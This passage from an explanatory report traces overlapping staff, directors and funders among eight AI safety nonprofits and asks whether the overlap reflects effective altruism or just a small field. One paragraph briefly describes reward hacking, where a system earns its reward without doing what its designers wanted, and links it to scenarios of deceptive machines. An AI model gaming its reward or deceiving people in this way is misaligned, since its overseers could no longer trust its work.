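All of the eight except CAIS are connected to another member of the group through staff or directors. Gleave of FAR.AI has sat on METR's board, and Cotra, who works at METR, sits on Epoch's. Two Epoch co-founders have ties to other organizations: Hobbhahn started Apollo, and Heim is now an adjunct fellow at GovAI. GovAI also has a Pablo Villalobos on its staff, who is almost certainly the Epoch co-founder of that name. METR came out of ARC, and Christiano sat on the boards of both ARC and Redwood.

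GovAI's board has changed, but its directors still come from the same network. Dafoe described himself as a trustee in 2024, but GovAI now lists him only as an affiliate, so its board no longer includes a senior employee of Google DeepMind. The four current directors are Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner. By 2021, each of them had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, done research for GovAI or advised GovAI.

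Some of these people also have ties to donors. Ó hÉigeartaigh has assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports GovAI. Michael Aird, another GovAI affiliate, directs the AI programme at Longview, which also funds GovAI. Neither fact shows that a particular grant was improper or that either man took part in the decision. The contractor for the MATS census noticed the same pattern elsewhere. One man held senior positions at four organizations, and someone who knew the field explained that funders often took leadership or advisory roles in projects they had funded.

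In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported six of the eight organizations, all except Redwood and ARC. The grant was a small part of METR's income, but the same sum could pay several salaries at a smaller organization.

Any small, specialized field might have this much overlap. Few people know how to test an AI system for hidden goals, so organizations hire from one another and ask one another's experts to be directors. Without a comparison to another young field of similar size, the overlap can't show that effective altruism itself holds the group together.

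The network has also spread beyond the nonprofits. GovAI's affiliates include four people at Google DeepMind, the director of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs and a fellow of the European Council on Foreign Relations. Other people from the eight have gone to governments and frontier labs. These ties give the original group more contacts, but they don't necessarily bring people with different views into the nonprofits.

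Shared ideas may outlast grants and jobs. Roytburg and Miller argue that effective altruism has strongly influenced the field's direction, and they connect some of the field's technical problems to older thought experiments. For example, they relate "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, to Yudkowsky's scenarios about deceptive machines. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws on the Princeton ethnography to warn of a "monoculture", in which a close community with its own jargon stops noticing its mistakes. This problem could persist even if an organization replaced all its donors.

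Both readings are therefore partly right. METR no longer depends on its first donors, and Apollo may be moving in that direction. Epoch still depends on its first donors, and GovAI probably does too. The evidence on people is more uniform, with new leaders and directors at the seven connected organizations coming mostly from the existing circle.
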